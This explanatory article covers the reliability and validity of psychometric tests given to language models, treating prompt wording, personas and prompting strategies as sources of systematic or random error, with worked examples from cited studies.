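# How Prompt Changes Affect the Reliability and Validity of Psychometric Tests of AI Systems

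## What reliability and validity mean when a language model takes a test

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological attributes, such as personality, attitudes or reasoning ability, with tests. Researchers now give many of these tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers must present the test as text, called a prompt, and the answer is whatever the model produces next. This research has grown enough that *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews it as a field of its own.

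A language model's test score depends on the prompt as well as the model, sometimes on details that a human respondent would hardly notice. The score is reliable if it stays stable when such details change, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Both concepts are much older than language models, and applying them to a program takes some care.

### One questionnaire item, as the model receives it

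Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality questionnaires to 18 models, one item at a time. They assembled each prompt from standard parts, and a typical one looks like this:

| Part of the prompt | Example text | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instruction | "respond in a way that matches this description" | Asks for an answer in character |
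| Persona description | "I like to remodel homes" | Supplies the character |
| Item instruction | "Thinking about the statement" | Introduces a survey question |
| Item | "I see myself as someone who is talkative" | The statement to rate |
| Answer options | A (strongly disagree) to E (strongly agree) | The rating scale |

The persona is optional. A researcher who wants the model's default answers leaves out the first two rows.

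Researchers can then read off the model's answer in two ways. One is to let the model write and pick the letter out of its text. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, the same prompt should return the same text. If the model samples from its probabilities instead, the answer can change from run to run. The other way, which Serapio-García and colleagues used, is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the five letters as continuations of the prompt, without having it write anything.

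Suppose the probabilities are 0.05 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.15 for C, 0.50 for D and 0.20 for E. Taking the most probable option gives 4 points out of 5. Averaging over the probabilities gives 3.7. Sampling gives 4 half the time and a different score otherwise. So the readout affects the score even when the question stays the same. Token probabilities can also disagree with the answers models write out. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) acknowledge earlier findings of this in *The Unsampled Truth*, though they read token probabilities themselves.

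A psychometric instrument is a set of items and a rule for turning the answers into numbers. In the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire, agreeing with an item about being talkative raises the extraversion score, and agreeing with one about being quiet lowers it. The score is the average over all the extraversion items. Extraversion itself is a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

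Psychometric constructs are usually defined as characteristics of people, so applying them to models is awkward. Ye and colleagues use "construct", for models, to mean a systematic pattern in the responses, with no claim about an inner state. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, holds that a tester must first argue that the human construct applies to models at all. A person who endorses "I worry about the future" has a lasting self and some experience of time, and nobody has established either for current models. Ye and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy, but the pattern must still hold when, for example, the option labels change from letters to numbers.

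Schwager and colleagues point out that human testing separates the questionnaire from the person filling it in, whereas a prompt with a persona contains both. The model conditions on the whole prompt at once, with no boundary between the part that carries the construct and the rest. A tester therefore has to decide whether the score is supposed to describe the model or the model playing a given persona.

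### Systematic and random error

An observed score can be written as a sum:

$$X = T + S + E$$

Here X is the observed score, T the true score, S the systematic error and E the random error. The true score is the number an error-free procedure would return. If a man weighs 70 kilos and his bathroom scale reads 72 every morning, S is two kilos and E is zero. If another scale reads 69, 71.5, 70.2 and 69.3 on four tries, its error is random, and the readings average 70. Averaging cancels out the second scale's error, but the first scale's readings still average 72 however many times he weighs himself.

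Textbooks often write only X = T + E and define the true score, T, as the average over endless repetitions of the same procedure. Under that definition, T includes the two extra kilos. Giving them a separate term, S, makes the error explicit, but repetition alone cannot separate T from S. The tester of a language model needs evidence from outside the questionnaire, just as the man needs a second scale he has reason to trust.

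When a language model takes a test, random error includes variation from sampling and from the choice between equally good wordings. A tendency to agree with whatever an item claims is a systematic error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave a revised Big Five Inventory to three models. The models agreed with statements and also with their opposites, a bias of up to 1.5 scale points. If such a bias is uniform, it cancels out of the average on a subscale with half its items worded toward the trait and half against it, but it shifts the score by its full amount when all the items are worded in the same direction.

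### Reliability as a share of variance

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the things being measured. Variance is the standard deviation squared. If the weights of a group of adults have a standard deviation of 10 kilos, and a scale's errors have a standard deviation of 2 kilos, the variances are 100 and 4, so the reliability is 100/104, or 0.96. For a team of rowers in one weight class, whose weights have a standard deviation of 1 kilo, the same scale has a reliability of only 1/5, or 0.20.

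Reliability is a property of a set of scores, so it depends on which respondents are in the set. An inventory will tend to look reliable across personas written to be as different as possible, and it may look unreliable across five chatbots with similar training. A single model answering a single prompt has no reliability coefficient, because there is no variation between respondents to measure. Serapio-García and colleagues dealt with this by running each questionnaire 1,250 times per model, under varied combinations of persona descriptions and instructions, and treating each combination as a simulated respondent.

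Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate the share by repeating the measurement and checking whether the objects keep the same relative positions. The forms of reliability differ in what researchers repeat.

Test-retest reliability is measured by repeating the same prompt. High reliability can be trivial to achieve with a model. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens, and Lin notes that at temperature zero a model gives near-perfect consistency between runs, under conditions that may be the least representative of ordinary use. A high figure obtained this way reflects the removal of randomness and is very weak evidence about anything else.

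Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of scores between two versions of a test built to be interchangeable. For language models, Lin treats prompts as parallel forms if they mean the same thing but differ in wording, option labels or response format. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, uses an example to show why this matters in practice. A team ranks ten models on a benchmark, and the top two trade places when a colleague reruns it the next day with a slightly different prompt template, a different random seed and other small changes.

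Internal consistency is the degree to which the items of a subscale agree with each other. It can be estimated from a single administration, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when the items correlate more strongly and when there are more of them. Alpha is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because it doesn't show why the items agree. If a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the prompt for the later ones, and some of the agreement may come from the model staying consistent with its own text. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided this by presenting each item separately. But their simulated respondents differed in instruction wording and answer format as well as in persona, so a wording that raised scores on every extraversion item would also make those items correlate, which would increase alpha even though the persona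 hadn't caused the correlation.

### How a score can be reliable and wrong

If a scale reads two kilos high, three people who weigh 60, 70 and 80 kilos get readings of 62, 72 and 82. The differences between the readings and their variance are the same as on a perfect scale, and so is any coefficient based on differences. This is why the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work that the American Educational Research Association publishes with its partner bodies, treat systematic error as a threat to validity and exclude it from the error that reliability describes.

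The argument holds only if the error is the same for every model. If an instruction adds half a point to one model's score and more than a full point to another's, it also changes the difference between their scores. Because this distortion recurs on every run, it counts as a real difference between the models in a retest coefficient, so reliability can go up even as the measurement gets worse.

Random error is unrelated to anything outside the test, so it can only weaken the correlation between the score and whatever the score should predict. That correlation cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Lin gives the example of a score with a reliability of 0.40, which could correlate at most about 0.63 with even a perfectly measured criterion. By comparison, the revised Big Five Inventory has retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 in people over eight weeks.

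A test's validity coefficient can be no higher than the square root of its reliability, so the choice of reliability coefficient matters. A retest coefficient near 1 at temperature zero puts almost no limit on validity, but it covers only variation between runs. A claim about a model's extraversion under any reasonable wording requires a coefficient calculated across different wordings, which could be a good deal lower.

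### Construct validity

A test meant to predict job performance can be checked against later job records, but no single outcome can settle whether a test of anxiety proneness works. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl proposed placing the construct in a "nomological network", a set of stated laws connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe, and then checking the predictions. In their example, a test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims make it hard to argue that it measures academic aspiration instead.

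They also discussed an experiment, similar to editing a prompt, in which people take the same test under different directions, either "tell the truth" or "make yourself look good to an employer." They argued that if a passing influence like this changes the scores widely, there are definite limits on reading any one score as the person's typical behavior.

*Validity* (Messick, 1989) combines the various kinds of validity evidence into an overall judgment of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. Validity applies to an interpretation of the scores, so it is careless to call a questionnaire "validated" without saying for whom and for what, even with human respondents, and worse to carry that label over to a language model.

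Six years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways for an interpretation to fail. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it can pick up construct-irrelevant variance, which is score differences that come from something else. For example, a history exam can be so hard to read that it partly measures reading. Messick called this "excess reliable variance", and because it is reliable, checking a test's consistency won't reveal it. Cronbach and Meehl had earlier described a test of reasoning about data whose scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. They warned that high internal consistency may even lower validity. The experiment by Dorner and colleagues fits this warning, because alpha could look good while the models' answers failed to show the five-factor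 structure that the questionnaire has in people.

As Messick admitted, people can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics, for example, contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a legitimate part of a test of broader mathematical competence. Whether a persona in a prompt is irrelevant also depends on what the tester set out to measure.

### Facets

A single error term E combines every source of measurement error. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, separates these sources. It defines a facet as any condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the items, the wording of the instruction, the run, or the judge who scores a free-text answer. The observed score is one sample from all the scores the tester might have obtained, and each facet can make that sample unrepresentative.

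A facet is random if the levels used stand for a wider set. Ten paraphrases of an instruction are normally a random facet, because another ten would have done as well. A facet is fixed if the levels used are the only ones of interest. If a company will deploy its model with one of two system prompts (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and wants to know how the model scores under each, the system prompt is a fixed facet with two levels. Averaging over the two would hide the separate scores the company wants. The same instruction can belong to a random facet in one study and a fixed facet in another, depending on what each study is trying to find out.

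### Two pairs of prompts

The first pair differs by a persona:

> Rate how well this statement describes you, from 1 to 5: "I see myself as someone who is talkative."

> Answer as a night-shift archivist who dreads small talk. Rate how well this statement describes you, from 1 to 5: "I see myself as someone who is talkative."

The added sentence gives the model a reason to answer lower, and rewording the rest of the prompt would not remove that reason. The drop is either an error or the effect under study, depending on what the test is meant to measure.

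The other pair comes from two published templates for personality items, which both present the model with a statement beginning with "You" and differ mainly in how they ask for the rating. *CAPE* (2025) asks the model to "select the most accurate description of how well this statement applies to you", while *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) asks it to "identify how accurately this statement describes you". With the same statement and options, a person would have no reason to answer the two differently. If a model does, the difference is not evidence about its extraversion. Two wordings are too few to show whether one of them consistently raises or lowers scores or whether the model's answers vary with phrasing in no consistent direction.

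## Deciding which parts of the prompt are being measured

The archivist's lower extraversion score is an error only if the score is meant to describe the model without a persona. So the tester has to specify what the score describes, known in generalizability theory as the object of measurement, before choosing what to vary in a prompt.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, puts this decision first. A study can use a model as a research tool (to code interview answers, say), describe the model's own behavior, simulate a human population with it, or treat it as a theory of how human minds work. Each use needs more evidence than the one before. A coding tool has to agree with competent human coders, whereas a simulated population has to match real survey data in its averages, spread and correlations between variables. Showing that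 a model does a task accurately is not enough to support a claim that it can reason about other people's beliefs.

The choice of object also changes what an analysis of the same data can show. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studies benchmarks in which one language model grades other models' answers. The analysis shows how good the grading is if the object is the benchmark item, but if the object is the competing systems, it shows whether the benchmark can tell them apart, which is what most leaderboard readers want to know.

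### Three claims about one chatbot

Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot scores 3.5 out of 5 on extraversion. That sentence could stand for any of these claims:

- **Default claim:** the chatbot scores 3.5 as its developer ships it, when nobody has told it who to be.
- **Role claim:** the model scores 3.5 when it plays one named role, such as the archivist.
- **User claim:** the chatbot scores 3.5 on average across the prompts its users write, with all their personas, odd phrasings and half-finished conversations.

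A part of the prompt belongs to the target if changing it would give the tester a different thing to measure. Every other part is either a fixed condition, which limits the claim to a stated value, or a random facet. The usual parts of a prompt then sort like this:

| Part of the prompt | Default claim | Role claim | User claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Fixed condition: none | Target: the role. Random facet: the words that describe it | Random facet: whatever personas users assign, including none |
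| System prompt | Target: the text the product ships with | Fixed condition: one stated text, or none | Target: the text the product ships with |
| Instruction | Random facet | Random facet | Random facet: requests in users' own words |
| Item wording | Random facet | Random facet | Random facet |
| Option order | Fixed condition: both directions, averaged | Fixed condition: both directions, averaged | Random facet: the orders users choose |
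| Option symbols | Random facet | Random facet | Random facet |
| Conversation history | Fixed condition: empty | Fixed condition: empty | Random facet: real conversations of varying length |

Some of these entries depend on details of the claim. Under the role claim, the persona's role is the target, but its wording is only one of many that could describe that role. "You work nights in an archive and hate chatting" would do as well as the archivist sentence from the earlier example. The system prompt is part of the target for a finished product, but it is a random facet of the user claim if the model's users are developers who each write their own.

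To report a score on a named, published questionnaire, a tester must keep the item wording fixed. Lin advises against reusing published items word for word, because they may have been in the model's training data and the model could be retrieving an answer. A tester who follows that advice is making a claim about the trait, and each wording of an item is then a sample of the ways it could be worded.

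A rating scale has only two sensible orders, ascending and descending, so a tester can run both instead of sampling. Conversation history is easy to overlook because most tests start from an empty conversation without saying so. An empty history suits the default claim, but a real user's conversation is no longer empty after the first message, and users seldom give a chatbot a rating scale. For the user claim, the tester therefore has to place the questionnaire items in contexts that resemble real use.

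A single design can include both random and fixed facets. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, treats writing tasks and raters as random and the two types of task as fixed.

### When a prompt effect is scatter and when it is a shift

Whether a prompt change is random or systematic depends on which prompts the claim covers and whether the effects average to zero across them.

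Let *m(p)* be the expected score under prompt *p*, and let *P* be the set of prompts that the claim covers. The claim is about the average of *m(p)* over that set, written μ_P, and the effect of any one prompt is its distance from that average:

$$e(p) = m(p) - \mu_P$$

These effects cancel over *P*, by definition. If the tester draws prompts at random from *P*, the average score gets closer to μ_P as the number of prompts grows. If the tester draws them from some other set *Q*, the average gets closer to μ_Q instead, and running more prompts does not reduce the gap between μ_Q and μ_P.

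For example, a chatbot with no persona might score 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8 under four equally good instructions. The scores scatter around their average of 3.5, with wording effects of −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. If adding the archivist persona lowers every score by 1.2, the average falls to 2.3. This is the correct score for the role claim, but for the default claim it contains a systematic error of 1.2 points, which averaging over the four instructions does not remove.

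For the user claim, the effect of personas depends on which ones users ask for. Suppose a talkative party host scores 1.2 points above the no-persona average of 3.5. If hosts and archivists are equally common, their effects cancel and the personas only add scatter around 3.5. If a fifth of users want the host and nobody wants the archivist, the average over users is 3.74. A tester who leaves personas out will then underestimate that average by 0.24, even though leaving them out is right for the default claim.

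The same reasoning applies to paraphrases. If a tester writes ten paraphrases of an instruction and they all begin with "Please answer honestly", averaging the scores across them will not remove whatever effect those words have.

Even at temperature zero, where each paraphrase can return the same answer every time, the result is random in the sense that it depends on which paraphrase the tester happened to choose. Similarly, the heights of a hundred people don't change while a pollster measures them, but another pollster would have picked a different hundred people.

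Rerunning one prompt does not test that choice, even if the results agree closely. *The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) describes software that gives language models questionnaires on political and moral attitudes. Ten runs with the same prompt often had a standard deviation below 0.1 on a seven-point scale, at both temperature zero and temperature one. Lin notes that hardware rounding and unannounced model updates can change the output even at temperature zero.

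### The single-prompt trap

If twenty laboratories each wrote one instruction and tested the same chatbot, the effects of wording would vary randomly across laboratories and mostly cancel out in the average. Within any one laboratory, the effect is constant because the same wording is used for every item and every run. The laboratory whose instruction produced a score of 3.8 will get about 3.8 each time it repeats the study, and it can't tell from its own data that the figure is 0.3 too high. In the equation X = T + S + E, the effect of wording is therefore part of the random term (E) across laboratories but part of the systematic term (S) within one.

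Collecting more data makes this worse in one respect, because it increases the tester's confidence. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, demonstrated this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. Three language models judged every match under five versions of the judging prompt, and the average over all fifteen combinations served as the true value. A 95 percent confidence interval ought to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Intervals built from one judge and one prompt came reasonably close with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78 percent of the time. The extra matches had narrowed the interval around the average of one configuration. (Part of the shortfall comes from the single judge, so it is not a measure of wording alone.)

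The same prompt can affect some models more than others, so comparing models under the same prompt does not always solve the problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports one such case. The test uses a model's internal activations to measure whether it distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use. Researchers compare activations under prompts that announce an evaluation with activations under prompts that look like everyday requests, and score how well the difference separates new examples.

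Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs and kept the task text identical. Across four sizes of one model family, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one pair, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both results lie within the range that the 36 pairs produced.

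Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends were not just noise. When Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the scoring items, they agreed at 0.874, so each pair of framings produced a repeatable trend with scale, though the trend differed between pairs. With one pair, the reliability of differences between models was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

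Noël relates this to the mistake of treating a sample of stimuli as if it were the whole set, which the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973. The size of the effect depends on the 36 pairs, which Noël designed rather than sampled from what researchers write. Blander framings might have produced less disagreement.

In other tests, wording has little effect on its own. On a safety benchmark, Messing attributes less than 0.5 percent of the variance to the wording of the judging prompt alone, but the interaction between wording and the choice of judge accounts for another 12.4 percent. A tester who has run only one prompt cannot tell how much its wording affects the results.

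### Whether prompting strategies belong in one set

Telling the model to reason step by step before it answers, known as chain-of-thought prompting, is a larger change than the mild one of rewording an instruction. Researchers disagree about whether a prompt changed this way still belongs to the same set as the reworded versions.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) treats the choice of prompt as a source of error. Hardy and Kim had 16 models rate the quality of teaching from transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher had added to pupils' learning. They tested each model with a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt, and a prompt with extra details of the scoring rubric, which imitated retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. They treated the three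 prompts as a sample of the strategies in common use. Their median estimate was that the choice of prompt, taken alone, accounts for 2 percent of the variation in the models' error. They concluded that a new prompt is unlikely to bring large improvements unless it works very differently.

Messing treats prompts as interchangeable only if they share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. Switching to chain-of-thought can change how software reads the answers, or even what the test measures, so Messing recommends treating it as a separate factor in the design.

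In Messing's data, the estimated effect of prompts depends heavily on whether one prompt is included. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, average accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four prompts, and all the effects involving prompts accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the estimated mean. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it broke off before giving an answer. Messing excluded this prompt. If it had been included and the incomplete responses counted as wrong, the effects involving prompts would have accounted for 70 percent of the variance.

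A more ordinary weakness of Hardy and Kim's design is that three is a small sample. The 95 percent interval around their 2 percent estimate runs from 0 to 58 percent. They interpret the long upper tail as brittleness, meaning that a prompt can occasionally add a great deal of error. They may be right, but three draws would leave a wide interval in any case. In the same analysis, the interval is 1 to 62 percent for the four rubric items and 2 to 18 percent for the 16 models. Each strategy also had only one template per task, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of reasoning step by step from the effect of the template's wording.

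Hardy and Kim base their conclusion on the interactions as well as on that one figure, and they state that their estimates hold only for the kinds of prompt they sampled. The interaction between prompt and model is small, at 0 to 4 percent, and is estimated much more precisely. The three-way interaction of prompt, model and transcript is larger, at 14 percent, but it means that a prompt that helps a model on one lesson may not help it on the next.

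*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) takes a halfway position in examining essay-scoring software with four types of scoring component. It limits its findings to those four, but also projects what would happen with more of them by treating the four as exchangeable members of a larger pool, and it is explicit about doing both. Researchers could do the same for prompting strategies, but exchangeability is hard to defend there because people choose a strategy such as chain-of-thought for the effect they expect it to have. Messing treats models as a fixed factor because researchers select them deliberately, and the same argument applies fairly well to strategies.

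Messing sometimes defines prompt variants more broadly. In tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, Messing counts different harnesses as prompt variants. Changing the harness is a much bigger change than paraphrasing a prompt, because a harness determines the tools and the working loop as well as the system prompt. Counting harnesses as variants makes sense for a claim about how a model performs across the harnesses in use, but not for a claim about one product.

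The claim being made also determines how to treat prompting strategies. If a school might adopt any strategy, a claim about what the school can expect covers all of them, so Hardy and Kim's set of strategies is right in principle but needs to be much larger. For a psychometric test, reporting a separate score for each strategy, with several wordings of each, is safer because readers can average published scores themselves but can't recover them from a published average.

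### One respondent or a population of personas

It is obvious who the respondent is in a human test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that researchers have not agreed on what counts as the respondent when they test a language model. Benchmarks usually treat each model as an individual. Some studies treat a single model as a distribution of answers and compare that distribution with the answers of a human population, and others use personas to turn one model into many respondents.

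Sühr and colleagues accept that different purposes may call for different choices, but they object to making those choices ad hoc, because much of measurement theory needs a defined population. The developers of a personality questionnaire might calibrate it on English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, for example. Until a researcher defines what counts as one respondent, nobody can say which population a language model belongs to or what a representative sample of it would be. Counting every model as a respondent is also a problem, because many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from a handful of pretrained ones. Sühr and colleagues would rather stop using human tests on AI systems and build new ones, partly because of evidence that the items are not related to one another in models as they are in people.

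Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos take nearly the opposite view of personas. They run each questionnaire with a minimal baseline prompt, with a prompt that tells the model it has no particular political bias, and with personas ranging from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. They argue that people also present themselves differently in a job interview than in an anonymous survey, and that psychologists have learned to work with this. They treat the variability as "signal rather than noise", and object that a single score for a model discards information about how much its score changes with the prompt.

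When a model answers as a progressive, its score describes what it has learned about progressives' attitudes and is not evidence about progressives themselves. Scores from different personas support claims about how the model answers in each role, and the range between them is also a valid thing to measure. The prompt about having no bias assigns a role too, since it tells the model who to be. Only the minimal baseline can support a claim about how the model answers by default.

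Their further idea that averaging over many contexts reveals a model's "psychological center of gravity" is harder to accept, because an average over personas depends on which personas the researcher wrote. Suppose a model scores 2 as a liberal, 4 at baseline and 6 as a conservative, for an average of 4. If the researcher adds another conservative persona that also scores 6, the average rises to 4.5, though the model hasn't changed. The average is meaningful only if the personas represent a real set, such as the personas that users assign.

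Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos also cite Serapio-García and colleagues' findings on rephrasing as evidence that models contain several patterns of response. But rephrasing an instruction, unlike changing the persona, does not assign the model a different character, so differences in its responses to two paraphrases are a poor guide to the characters it can play. The software also describes each persona in only one wording, which exposes every role score to the single-prompt trap.

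The choice of respondent affects how the statistics should be interpreted. A reliability coefficient calculated across personas is not evidence that the questionnaire distinguishes between models. A thousand personas played by one model are also not a thousand independent people, and Lin warns that treating their answers as independent exaggerates statistical significance. Lin recommends that researchers decide on the unit of analysis before collecting data.

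## Writing paraphrases and measuring the scatter they cause

A tester who treats wording as a random facet needs a sample of wordings. One prompt that asks for something slightly different can produce most of the scatter in the results. If the prompts all sound alike, the tester can underestimate the scatter that other people's wordings would cause.

### What has to stay the same

Applied to the questionnaire item about being talkative, Messing's five conditions for interchangeable prompts look like this:

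| Keep constant | A rewording that keeps it | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Rate how well this describes you" becomes "Indicate how well this fits you" | "Rate how well this describes a good assistant" |
| Content | "is talkative" becomes "talks a lot" | "is talkative" becomes "is friendly with strangers" |
| Answer format | "from 1 to 5" becomes "on a scale of 1 to 5" | Asking for a sentence instead of a number |
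| Level of reasoning | "Give your rating" becomes "State your rating" | "Think it over step by step, then give your rating" |
| Scoring | One rule reads the number from every reply | Written answers for some wordings, token probabilities for others |

Messing also assumes that no variant is systematically better than the others. Testers can check this only from the scores, not by reading the prompts, so they may be tempted to drop variants that give odd results. Doing so makes the remaining scatter look smaller than it is. It is safer to write down the reasons for excluding a variant before running the test, and to exclude variants only for those reasons.

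Content is the hardest condition to judge. Messing gives "Is this post hateful?" and "Does this contain hate speech?" as an example of two equivalent wordings. Most posts would get the same answer to both. But a post that quotes a slur to condemn it arguably contains hate speech without being hateful, so a careful reader could answer the two questions differently. If a model does the same, the tester will record a response to a difference in meaning as scatter.

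Some rewritten items are new items rather than paraphrases. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, adapted two personality questionnaires to suit language models. "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", and "Is generally trusting" became "Tends to accept premises without question". The first change alters what the item measures, since a person can focus on negative aspects, as a proofreader does, without being depressed. They made these changes to remove references to human experience, and they warn that the adapted versions can't match the construct validity of the originals. Items like these belong in a separate questionnaire with its own score, because including them in a set of paraphrases would add differences in content to differences in wording.

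### Who writes the variants and who checks them

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases. Messing had a Claude model rephrase a seed instruction and kept the original benchmark prompt as one of the five variants. The April 2026 version of the paper identifies this model as Claude Opus 4.6 in one place and Claude Haiku 4.5 in another. Messing says the resulting estimates of prompt sensitivity are a lower bound, because paraphrases from one model may resemble each other more than prompts written by different researchers would.

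A model asked for ten versions of an instruction may return ten polite, complete sentences of about the same length, with the rating scale in the same place each time. Researchers working separately would also write blunt fragments, long preambles and prompts that put the scale before the statement. Averaging over the ten polite versions gives a good estimate for polite versions, but the narrow spread of their scores would make that estimate look more general than it is.

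Messing tested the method by simulating prompts with unequal variances, and the projections stayed within 2 percent of the right answer even when the variances differed by a factor of up to eight. This is reassuring about the statistics, but the simulation drew its prompts from a distribution that Messing specified, so it can't show how far the wordings people really use lie outside the sample.

Tosato and colleagues worked on a larger scale, using Qwen3 235B to write 100 rewordings of every question, which two of the researchers then validated and improved. Qwen3 235B was also one of the models they tested. Its own phrasing may be more familiar to it than to the other models, so its scatter under these paraphrases may not be comparable with theirs. The results show no sign of a problem, but a tester can avoid the doubt by using a model that isn't being tested to write the paraphrases. A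 mix of several models and a few people who haven't seen each other's versions is better still. Templates from earlier studies are also useful, because different researchers wrote them for their own purposes.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful check that paraphrased items are equivalent to the originals. GPT-5 rephrased each item in questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, two researchers adjusted the results by hand, and 150 participants in the United States answered both versions. If people also change their answers, the new wording may have changed the question. People's answers also vary slightly for no particular reason, so their consistency across the two versions is a fairer standard for a model than perfect agreement.

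A tester who can't pay 150 participants can show each pair of wordings to a few readers and ask whether somebody could honestly agree with one and disagree with the other. This would catch the hate speech example, but it would probably miss small differences in strength, such as between "talkative" and "very talkative", unless the readers also rate how strong each version is.

Another benefit of new wordings, according to Jung and colleagues, is that they can't have been in the model's training data. But this complicates comparison with the original. If a model has memorized the usual answer to a published item but has to work out its answer to the new version, a difference between the two answers may come mostly from memory rather than sensitivity to wording. Comparing several new versions with each other avoids that problem.

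### Turning answers into a measure of scatter

The basic design is to give the model every item several times under each paraphrase. Averaging the item scores within one paraphrase gives that paraphrase's score, and the standard deviation of the paraphrase scores is the scatter. For the chatbot that scored 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8 under four instructions, the scatter is 0.26 points.

Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. If the model samples its answers, the four scores would differ a little even if all four instructions were identical. The tester can estimate that part from the repeated runs and subtract it:

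$$s_W^2 \approx s_M^2 - \frac{s_R^2}{R}$$

Here s_M² is the variance of the paraphrase scores, s_R² is the variance between runs of the same prompt, R is the number of runs per paraphrase, and s_W² is the variance due to wording. The four scores have a variance of 0.067. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each paraphrase ran five times, s_R²/R is 0.04/5, or 0.008. Subtracting this leaves a wording variance of 0.059, which is a standard deviation of 0.24. Wording therefore accounts for about 88% of the variance in this example.

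The scatter also depends on which part of the prompt varies. An instruction applies to every item, so wording that raises the answers raises the whole score. When the items are reworded separately, the effects partly cancel out. Suppose rewording makes the answer to each item vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, independently of the other items. The extraversion scale of the Big Five Inventory has eight items, so its average would have a standard deviation of only 0.3/√8, or about 0.11. A study that reports scatter for each item will therefore give a larger figure than one that reports it for the scale score, even if both use the same data.

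Another common measure is the share of answers that stay the same after a change. It's easy to understand and needs no statistical model, but it ignores the size and direction of the changes. If a paraphrase raises five answers out of ten by a point and lowers the other five by a point, every answer changes but the average stays the same. If a paraphrase lowers one answer in ten by two points, 90 percent are unchanged but the average drops by 0.2. A tester who reports a scale score needs the scatter of that score, and can add the share of unchanged answers as information about single items.

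With yes-or-no questions, the share of unchanged answers can also mislead, because a model that tossed a coin for every answer would agree with itself about half the time. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) address this by adapting Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between human coders that corrects for chance. They treat answers to different paraphrases roughly as if they came from different coders.

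### Prompt effects on a benchmark score

For the MMLU test in the April 2026 version of Messing's paper, three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) answered 200 multiple-choice questions with five prompts at three temperatures, eight times each. The software stopped every response after 16 tokens, which is enough for an answer letter but too short for most explanations.

With a token limit like that, every variant has to ask for a letter. If a variant left out that instruction, a model could reasonably start with an explanation and run out of tokens before answering. The omission would change the answer format, so the scoring rule would no longer fit the answers.

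A mismatch between the prompt and the token limit would cause the lost answers, though they would look like sensitivity to wording. Raising the limit or restoring the missing instruction would probably recover most of them, but a tester can reduce the scatter among equivalent prompts only by averaging. A prompt like this therefore doesn't belong in an estimate of paraphrase scatter. A company already using it in a product would still want to know about the lost answers, because they would affect the product.

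A percentage for "prompt sensitivity" also needs a label stating what it is a percentage of. In the April version, prompts alone account for 0.5 percent of the variance of single answers, and the interaction between prompt and model accounts for another 1.5 percent. Messing describes the prompt effect there as negligible.

Prompts account for a much larger share of the variance in a benchmark score. The score averages over 200 questions, so the variance from the questions and from random variation in single answers shrinks by a factor of 200. An evaluation with one prompt doesn't average over prompts, so the variance they cause doesn't shrink. By Messing's formula, the 2 percent due to prompts stays at 2, while the other 98 or so shrinks to about 0.5. Prompts then account for about four fifths of the variance in one model's score from a single prompt and a single run. A tester comparing published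 figures needs to know whether each one describes single answers or the average, and how many prompts went into it.

### Scatter in questionnaire answers

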